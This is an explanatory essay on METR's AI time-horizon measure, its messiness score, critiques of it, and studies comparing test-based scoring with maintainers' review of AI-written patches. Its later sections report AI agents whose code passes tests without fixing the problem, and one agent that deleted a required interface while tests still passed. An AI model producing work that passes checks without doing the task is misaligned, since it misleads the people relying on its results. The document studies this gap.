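# Messiness, ambiguity and sparse feedback in measures of AI time horizons

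## What an AI time horizon measures and what it leaves out

An AI time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands to a computer and reads the results until it submits an answer. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

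The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted one scale for models of very different strength in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Ordinary benchmarks do not provide one, because models soon score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Measured in human time, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 had a horizon of 2 seconds and its o3 from 2025 had a horizon of 110 minutes. The best horizon doubled about every seven months over that period, and faster from 2024 on.

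### How METR builds the figure

Each task is a package of written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. METR first pays people, called baseliners, to do the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computer environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The human baseline is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Some people take several times as long as others, and an ordinary average would give slow workers too much weight. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that using an ordinary average would raise the average times by about 25%.

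Failed human attempts do not count toward the estimate of a task's length. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, explained that people fail for reasons that reveal little about the task, such as never having used a particular tool, getting bored, or quitting early to find a task with better odds of a bonus. Dropping the failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the attempts at them succeed. Noise works in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its own modelling choices, pointed out that estimates for the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be too high, as extreme values usually are.

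The agents then attempt every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for yes-or-no outcomes, to the pass rates. With logarithms to base 2 the curve is:

logit(p) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.10 at 25%. If a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The logit falls by the slope β each time the task length doubles. METR writes the equation with natural logarithms, so multiplying its β by 0.69 gives the β used here. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour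 tasks.

The smooth curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is therefore only partly a matter of luck from one attempt to the next, and something other than length separates the tasks an agent can do from those it cannot. The fit can also go wrong where there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

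### The tasks, and why a program scores them

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering problems. The other 66, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person seconds. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the others.

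One of the eight-hour tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe is to speed up a Python tool for backtesting, which means replaying past trades to see how a strategy would have done. The agent has to make the tool about 30 times faster by moving calculations onto a graphics processor, without losing any of its functions. This is serious engineering, but the task is very tidy. The target is a number, a program can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's, and only the agent changes the files.

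The tasks are tidy largely because of how they are scored. Evaluating one new model takes about a thousand runs, and each run must be scored consistently, whether an agent or a person did the task. Human graders are slow and disagree. When METR had people grade solutions to a few real issues from one of its own code repositories, outside contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%, while those of the code's maintainers correlated at 88–91%. This suggests that few people know a project well enough to grade it reliably by hand. Rein gave creative fiction as an example of work whose quality is very hard to check with code. The need for automatic scoring is one main reason the suite is mostly software. The other is that METR worries most about AI systems that speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks.

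Automatic scoring introduces a bias, as METR acknowledges in its January post. Any task that a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward each time a check passes. AI companies train their models heavily in this way, so METR's tasks are similar to what the models have been trained on most.

A time horizon is a rough estimate even of what it is meant to measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 gave a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR's next update appeared that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable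 Tasks* (2026).

### Instructions, feedback and change

Real work differs from these tasks in many ways, and Kwa and colleagues rated their own tasks on sixteen of them. Three of these matter most in judging how far a time horizon applies to messy tasks.

Tasks differ in how completely they are specified. A stranger could follow a shopping list with brands and quantities, but "get something for dinner" leaves out who is eating, what they had yesterday and how much to spend, so the shopper has to know these things, ask, or guess. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that the agent and the human baseliner start with the same information. Rein remarked that much of the challenge in the real world is working out what to do.

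METR's experiment with its own code repository shows how much missing information slows people down. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same issues. In one case a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but the maintainers' times badly. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour of work for a capable newcomer, and someone who knows the project may need only a few minutes to do the same work.

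Feedback on a task varies in how soon and how clearly it shows success. Someone who changes a light bulb knows within a second whether it worked, but someone who prunes an apple tree has to wait until next summer, when a late frost may be to blame for a poor crop. A task can be scored automatically at the end without the agent ever seeing the score. But if a program can score the result, the agent can often write a similar test for itself and try again until it passes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that agents had trouble judging their own solutions when there was no easy check. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to guess a hidden function using queries it had to use sparingly. This evidence is an impression from transcripts, and it comes from a tidy suite and from models released in 2025 or earlier. It suggests that agents start to struggle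 well before feedback disappears.

The last factor is whether the setting changes during the work. At a market stall, for example, customers come and go, competitors cut their prices and the weather changes. METR calls an environment dynamic if it changes in ways that matter for success even when the agent does nothing. METR's tasks typically don't meet this definition. Very few of them penalise a single mistake, and none involves other autonomous agents who might cooperate, compete or get in the way.

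A task can have a changing environment, unclear instructions or sparse feedback without having the other two. Chess has complete rules and a clear result, but the position changes with each of the opponent's moves. A gardener with exact instructions and a plot where little changes unexpectedly still waits months to see the outcome. So when an AI succeeds less often on a messy task, any one of these properties, or several together, may be the cause.

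Subject matter is a separate source of error. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. A short horizon outside software therefore does not by itself show that ambiguity or slow feedback was the cause. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change only one of these conditions.

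### Turning a fall in success into a shorter horizon

Such experiments usually report success rates rather than horizons, but the logistic curve can convert one to the other. The calculation below uses METR's formula and is not a result METR has published.

Suppose an agent succeeds at rate p1 on tasks of human time t. Someone then makes the instructions vaguer or the grading stricter, and the rate on the same tasks becomes p2. Let h1 be the original horizon and h2 the effective horizon, meaning the one the agent shows under the messier conditions. The curve gives two equations:

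logit(p1) = β (log₂ h1 − log₂ t)

logit(p2) = β (log₂ h2 − log₂ t)

Subtracting the first from the second removes t, and what remains is the conversion rule:

h2 / h1 = 2^((logit(p2) − logit(p1)) / β)

We can estimate the rule's β from METR's 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. At the 80% horizon the logit is 1.39, so a ratio of 5 gives a β of 1.39 / log₂ 5 = 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.6. If success falls from 50% to 25%, the logit drops by 1.10, the exponent is −1.10 / 0.6 = −1.83, and the horizon shrinks to 0.28 of its former length. This is about 3.6 times shorter, so a ten-hour horizon becomes an effective horizon of 2.8 hours. With ratios of 4 and 6, the same fall in success makes the horizon 3.0 and 4.1 times shorter.

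Newer models make β harder to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which puts β near 0.4. METR's March analysis gives a reason to distrust so flat a slope. Agents sometimes fail trivially easy tasks, where a logistic curve predicts almost no failures, so the curve can fit those failures only by flattening everywhere. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, a ratio of about 4.5. METR also tried a single slope for all models, which predicted held-out tasks better than any of the alternatives and brings the ratio for Opus 4.6 back to about five. So 0.6 is a fair central value, and 0.4 is useful for checking how much depends on the choice of β.

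| Fall in success on the same tasks | Horizon shorter by, if β = 0.6 | Horizon shorter by, if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% to 60% | 3.1 times | 5.5 times |
| 50% to 25% | 3.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 50% to 10% | 13 times | 45 times |

Small falls in success rate convert to effective horizons reasonably well. For a fall to 10%, the two slopes give answers more than three times apart, so the effective horizon is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The slope may be off by more than the difference between these two. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, claims that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. An 80% horizon cannot be longer than the 50% one, so if this claim and the 50% figures are both correct, the true 80% horizons must be much shorter, which would make β even smaller and every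 factor in the table larger.

The rule also assumes that the slope stays the same when conditions get messier. If vague instructions do little harm on a ten-minute task but ruin a ten-hour one, the curve becomes steeper and no single factor describes the change. The rule also treats t as fixed, but a person with vague instructions may need longer too. If the human baseline rises along with the difficulty, the effective horizon in human hours shrinks by less than the rule implies. Errors in t matter little, at least when the tasks are of similar length, because both equations use the same t. The rule can't produce a number when an agent fails every messy task, because the logit of zero is minus infinity.

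## METR's messiness score for its own tasks

METR's first attempt to measure how much messy conditions hurt agents' performance was in the paper that introduced the time horizon. In the first version of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) counted the messy features of METR's own tasks and checked whether agents did worse on tasks that had more of them. This method is weaker than making one tidy task messier and running it again, because two different tasks never differ only in messiness. But it covers about a hundred tasks and produced a number that people can try to apply to real work.

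### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no other autonomous agents take part, the agent seldom has to manage limited resources, one mistake rarely ruins a task, and the environment typically changes only when the agent acts. Because scoring is automatic, solutions must follow a fixed format and the agent rarely has to decide what a good result would look like. METR avoided tasks that one mistake could ruin partly to limit the cost of human baselines, since it would pay for each ruined attempt without getting a usable completion time.

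Later in the paper, they add that no task needs a mouse or involves a manager or colleague, and that few demand very high reliability.

Failed runs suggested that some of these differences matter. Agents had trouble judging their own answers and rarely looked for information they lacked. In one task, a file in the working folder explained how to use a programming interface, but agents usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In another, they had to read a file in an unknown encoding, and they tried one encoding after another without ever running the standard command that identifies it.

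### The sixteen factors

To turn these impressions into a score, Kwa and colleagues listed sixteen properties that they expected to be common in real work and to affect how well agents perform. The table paraphrases each one.

| Factor | A task gets a point if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real task, and nobody has cut it down to an easier piece |
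| Limited resource | success depends on spending something wisely that the agent cannot easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the possible score in the first half of the work |
| Dynamic environment | the setting changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
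| Difficult counterfactuals | it is hard to tell whether the agent's actions or something else caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone cannot settle the score |
| Implicit requirements | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | the agent lacks information about the scoring that would change what it should do |
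| Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of the agent's poor moves |
| No means of checking | the task supplies no way to check an answer during the work, and checking takes real effort |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others as things happen, or run several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a tool |
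| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it could not know in advance |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The paper's example of an implicit requirement is a request for a good small language model. A model could reach the required accuracy and still take a minute to produce each word fragment, which would make it useless.

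Two contractors and one researcher at METR labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but not the 66 tasks that take a person seconds. Each task got one point for every messy feature it had. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score higher, between 9 and 15 depending on the details.

The total combines the three properties that matter most here, which are sparse feedback, change and vague instructions, so two tasks may both score 5 for entirely different reasons. Sparse feedback is covered mainly by the factors for missing means of checking and difficult counterfactuals, and change by those for dynamic environments, opponents and coordination. Vague instructions are the least well covered. The factors for unclear scoring and implicit requirements come close, but none directly measures whether the instructions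 leave out what the person wanted.

### How much success falls with each point

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues first removed the effect of length. For each task, they compared agents' actual success rate with the rate the logistic curve predicts from the time humans take, and called the gap the excess success rate. If the curve predicts 60% on a one-hour task and the agent passes 45% of the time, the task was harder for the agent than its length suggests.

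They then fitted a straight line to the excess success rates of the HCAST tasks, with messiness as the predictor. The slope b was −0.081, and R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.251. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but the line did not explain about three quarters of the variation that remained after accounting for task length.

The paper defines the excess success rate in two ways, so the meaning of b is ambiguous. The caption of the plot that shows the line defines the excess as the observed rate minus the predicted rate. An appendix on how similarly different models perform divides that difference by the predicted rate. Under the first definition, each extra point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, so a predicted 50% becomes 42% and a predicted 20% becomes 12%. Under the second, each point lowers it by 8.1% of the predicted rate, so 50% becomes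 46% and 20% becomes 18%. The paper's summary, that a point reduces mean success by "roughly 8.1%", is consistent with both. The first definition is likelier to apply to b because it comes from the caption of the plot that shows the line. With a slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve, one point of messiness makes the horizon about 1.5 times shorter under the first definition and 1.2 times shorter under the second.

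In both cases, b measures only the difficulty that messiness adds for agents beyond what it adds for people. Messy tasks also take people longer, and a longer human baseline already lowers the predicted rate.

One small experiment in the paper shows how much messiness can lengthen the human baseline. METR took a task in which the agent searches folders of documents for a fact from a particular report. It replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer told the agent which report to look in. The human baseline rose from 24 minutes to 53. But o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded more often, 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original instructions called the document the "AR report" when its actual name was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed, whereas it searched more widely when it wasn't given the name.

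By METR's formula, these results would give o1 a horizon of about 11 minutes on the tidy version and 53 minutes on the messy one. The difference could be luck, since there were only about a hundred runs in all, and the experiment covers only one task. Still, it is the only experiment in the paper that changes a task's messiness and nothing else, and its result goes against the regression.

Several other things could make b too large or too small. Kwa and colleagues picked factors they thought would trouble current models, and they warn that this probably overstates the link between messiness and failure. They expect the adjustment to work less well for much older or newer models. Careless or inconsistent labels would make the link look weaker, since random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted line. The paper doesn't report how often the three raters agreed, and some questions are hard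 to answer consistently, such as how likely a fairly weak professional is to make an irreversible mistake. Messiness also correlates with length, and there are very few short, messy tasks, so if the logistic curve predicts too much success on long tasks, the regression will attribute the error to messiness.

### Extending the line to a research paper

Kwa and colleagues describe the line as a rough way to convey the size of the effect, and they do not use b to estimate how agents would do on real work. Such an estimate does not work, as trying it shows.

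If the line crosses zero at the mean score of 3.2, a score of 9 is 5.8 points higher and gives an excess success rate of 5.8 × −0.081, or −0.47. For a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, success then falls from 50% to 3% if b is a difference, or to 27% if b is a ratio. The table shows the horizons these rates imply under the conversion rule with a slope of 0.6.

| Messiness score | Success if b is a difference | Horizon shorter by | Success if b is a ratio | Horizon shorter by |
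|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (METR's mean) | 50% | no change | 50% | no change |
| 8 (no METR task is higher) | 11% | 11 times | 31% | 2.6 times |
| 9 (tidiest research paper) | 3% | 55 times | 27% | 3.2 times |
| 15 (messiest research paper) | below zero | none | 2% | 80 times |

The line predicts impossible success rates, below zero, even for scores that METR's tasks reach. If b is a difference, a task with a predicted rate of 30% falls to zero at a score of 6.9. A more sensible model would divide the horizon by the same factor for every point. With the factors of 1.2 and 1.5 from above, a score of 9 would make the horizon 3 to 9 times shorter, and a score of 15 would make it 9 to 86 times shorter. The same regression can therefore give a research paper an effective horizon anywhere from a third to nearly a hundredth of METR's figure.

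More careful arithmetic would not narrow this range, because METR has no tasks in it, and we can't tell from its data whether the ninth messy feature does as much harm as the fourth. It could do much more, for instance if an agent can cope with unclear scoring or a changing environment but not both. It could also do less, because messy features often go together. Someone running a market stall faces competitors who exploit mistakes, a changing setting and sales figures that could have many causes, which count as three points on the scale but may amount to one difficulty.

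The score also gives every factor the same weight, so being unable to reset a task counts as much as facing an opponent who exploits every weakness. The regression can't estimate the effect of a factor that barely varies among the tasks. A program scores all of METR's tasks, so the factor for scoring that isn't automatic can have had almost no influence on b. The tasks involve no other autonomous agents and their environments rarely change, so coordination and dynamic environments can't have had much influence either. The line therefore mostly reflects factors that a tidy suite can include, such as novelty or the need to look things up. Research papers and business deals are messy largely because of factors that METR's suite mostly lacks.

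### Whether agents improve as fast on messier tasks

The effect of messiness on forecasts depends on whether it shortens every model's horizon by a constant factor or slows the growth of horizons. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, models reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1. Halving every horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, horizons that were always ten times shorter would delay it by about two years.

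Kwa and colleagues split the labelled tasks into a messier and a cleaner half to see which of these was happening. They found that agents succeeded less often on the messier half but improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The March 2025 version already gave this figure and end date, so the figure probably comes from fitted trend lines and not from models released that May.

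This is some evidence for a constant factor, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The mean score is 3.2, so the messier half probably starts at 3 or 4, which is still very tidy compared with most jobs. Programs also scored the tasks in both halves. If AI companies' training on automatically scored tasks drives the trend, both halves would benefit, and the comparison would look the same even if progress were much slower on work that no program can score.

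Equal gains in percentage points can also mean different gains in horizon. Suppose the success rate rose by 40 points on both halves, from 30% to 70% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon would have grown faster on the messier tasks, doubling 3.7 times compared with 2.8 times on the cleaner ones.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's reply

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unrealistic for the graph to be very informative. He cites METR's five differences and its messiness score, and notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Because METR presents messy features as typical of real work, he thinks there is a strong case for making the result on the messier half the main one. He adds that the benchmark would not have had the impact it did if METR had publicised that result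 instead.

The 30% figure is less damaging than it seems. Messier tasks in the suite are also longer, so some of the failures come from length, which the time horizon already takes into account. Witkin also treats the messier half as the more realistic half, but only one of the sixteen factors asks whether a task comes from real life. Another gives a point for unusual constraints, which can be artificial. For example, one RE-Bench task asks for a language model built without division, which presumably earns that point, though few jobs require this. The figure is also old, since Witkin quotes the first version of the paper, which covered models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the labels predate the TH1.1 suite of METR (2026).

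METR gave no comment before the article appeared. The nearest thing to a reply is METR's January 2026 post on the limits of the measure, in which Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, answers critics in general without naming Witkin. Kwa concedes most of the point about realism, listing messiness, poorly defined goals and missing background knowledge among the ways the benchmark differs from the real world. He adds that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over tasks of that length, because some work that is hard to check is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. No METR task involves talking with a person, so he sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. He still stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

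Witkin's heavier objections are to the human baselines. He estimates that each task had about three successful attempts, by people METR mostly found through its employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. He is convinced that the baselines are too long because contractors were slow in METR's experiment with its own repository. Many of his readers replied that this would change the horizons but not the trend. He answers that specialists might speed up the long tasks more than the short ones, in which case the true trend would be slower.

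The repository experiment suggests the opposite, though it is very small. On the three issues that took a maintainer 5 minutes, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long. On the one that took 20 minutes, the contractor took about 5.5 times as long and didn't produce a usable fix. METR also found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit, and this overhead matters less on longer tasks. Both findings suggest that completion times are more inflated for short tasks, and correcting them would make the trend steeper.

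Even if Witkin is right about the direction of the error, only a very large error would remove the trend. Time horizons grew from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If the estimated times for the long tasks were inflated ten times more than those for the shortest ones, 8.4 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to about ten. Kwa similarly argues that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors linked to length would barely affect the doubling time. He also relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that errors in the estimated times of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

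In replies to readers on the website of Transformer, which published the article, Witkin went further and argued that the graph should not change people's views at all unless they doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That claim is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. His objections to METR's follow-up work, which found similar growth in other subjects, are stronger. He says that many of its human times are annotators' guesses, that its tasks are about as unrealistic as METR's own, and that AI companies train their models hard on those benchmarks. Agreement between benchmarks with the same flaws is weak evidence about work that lacks them, and so is the agreement between the two halves of METR's suite.

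## Code that passes its tests but cannot be used

Scoring the same work twice, once with a program and once holistically, can directly show what automatic scoring misses. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the whole result is usable. Open-source software suits this comparison well. Anyone can propose a change to a project's public code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and decide whether to merge it into the project. Many pull requests also include tests, small programs that check whether the new code behaves as it should. For many past changes, a program and people who know what the project would accept can therefore both score a new attempt.

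### Eighteen tasks scored twice

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, reports a small experiment of this kind, using 18 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from two large, mature projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every issue alone, with basic tools for reading and editing files and running commands. Researchers then scored its work using the human author's tests, which it had not seen.

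The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The researchers then picked one attempt at random for each of 15 tasks (they had no time for the other three) and checked by hand whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts (27%) had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge.

| Defect | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
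|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Key documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or type declarations | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality faults, such as long-winded, brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of the five defects. Except in the first row, attempts that passed the tests had about as many defects as those that failed. Only four attempts passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column, and the table supports only this broad pattern.

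In one stdlib-js task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as an emoji with a skin tone. Its function passed all 26 of the human author's tests and did the same as the human version. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, added unnecessary checks, and not provided adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. In a hypothesis task, the agent's code ignored rules that users can define, so it failed two tests, and the estimated repair time was 20 minutes. Automatic scoring counts only the first attempt as a success, though both needed about the same amount of work to finish.

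The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 attempts. For the four that passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. These estimates are rough because the people who made them had not written the original code and worked by comparing the agent's version with the human one.

The tasks were about as hard for the agent as their length predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 59 minutes on METR's own suite, so the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% it achieved. It may have done better than predicted, because the 1.3 hours are maintainers' time. If newcomers needed five times as long, the low end of what METR found in its own repository, these tasks would take them 6.5 hours, and the curve would predict only 16%. In a footnote, METR concludes the opposite,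 that these tasks should be easier than those in its suite, which looks like a mistake.

Fifteen failures in a row are compatible with anything from a modest to an enormous reduction in the time horizon. If 18% of the agent's work were fit to merge, this would still happen by chance about one time in twenty. By the conversion rule, a fall from 27% to 18% makes the horizon only 1.8 times shorter.

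### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. An attempt passes if it satisfies tests taken from the original human fix. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes, or patches, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

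They reviewed the patches on GitHub, where the projects do their normal reviews, and nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They knew that the patches had passed a test-based check. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate of the AI patches by 0.68, so that a model whose patches do as well as the human ones scores 100%. The adjusted acceptance rate for AI patches that passed the tests was roughly half, and the published figures imply that the unadjusted rate was a little over a third.

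The adjustment assumes that maintainers refuse good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjustment makes the AI models look better than they are. On the other hand, the human patches had already been through a real review, while the agents had one attempt and no review comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, which came from their own projects.

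Maintainers refused some patches over style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches were worse, and broke other code or did not fix the issue even though they passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

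Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI pointed out in July 2026 that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and may reject other correct solutions. This matters because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would refuse. The researchers checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for it hardly changed the results.

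The acceptance rate of around half is much higher than in the August experiment, where none of the four passing attempts was acceptable. The human versions of the SWE-bench patches change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August, so the agents had far less to document or get wrong. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which were enough to rule out all four attempts in August. Newer models may also account for some of the difference. If patch size is the main reason, automatic scoring overstates success more on long tasks than on short ones, and no single factor can convert one kind of horizon into the other.

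### How much shorter the horizon becomes

In an appendix to the maintainers' review, METR fitted two time horizons for each model, one to the test results and one to the maintainers' decisions. For the human times, it used SWE-bench's estimates, which are ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour. The last column below is the ratio of the two rounded horizons.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
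|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR estimates that scoring by tests overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon about sevenfold, and the geometric mean of the five ratios is about six. The individual horizons are uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the researchers had to extend the curves beyond the data. Even when scored by tests, GPT-5 has a horizon of 39 minutes on these tasks, compared with about two and a quarter hours on METR's own suite.

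Some of the factor of six reflects disagreement among maintainers, because the description of the fit mentions no correction for the 68% acceptance of human patches. By the published counts, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. The maintainers accepted patches for about 21%, or 31% after adjusting for their acceptance of human patches. With a slope of 0.6, the conversion rule gives a horizon 6.1 times shorter for a fall from 56% to 21%, in line with the fitted curves, and 3.3 times shorter for a fall to 31%. With a slope of 0.4, the horizon is 15 times shorter for the fall to 21% and 6.1 times shorter for the fall to 31%.

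For small patches, a factor of about three is the better estimate of what maintainers require beyond passing tests, because the factor of six comes from holding AI patches to a standard that a third of the merged human patches didn't meet on a second review.

The review does not settle whether measured horizons also grow more slowly under holistic scoring. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between acceptance rates and test scores seemed to narrow over time. METR draws no conclusion from its estimates of doubling times because they are too uncertain.

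### Would comments, clearer standards or newer models help?

METR does not claim that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. Neither study measured how much a round of comments would help, though the repair times from August suggest that many patches were close to mergeable.

Real projects, where reviewers do comment, offer an indirect check of whether comments close the gap. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares fixes for slow code by agents and by people. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' fixes and 95% of the people's, but projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the people's. These merge rates aren't strong evidence that comments don't close the gap, because many people merge their own work. Someone other than the author merged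 39% of the agents' fixes and 35% of the people's, so the figures don't show that reviewers are harder on agents.

Maintainer review catches defects that tests miss, but a merge doesn't prove that the code works. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 met their criterion for a real speed-up, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

Not being told a project's standards explains some of the agents' defects better than others. In August, the agent's instructions didn't mention documentation, but they did tell it to run any style checks the project had, and about three quarters of the attempts still had formatting, style or type errors. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes an agent working on a compiler that deleted an interface, a set of functions that other code relies on, even though the written requirements called for that interface. The tests still passed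 because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error, but the missing interface would hinder later work on the compiler.

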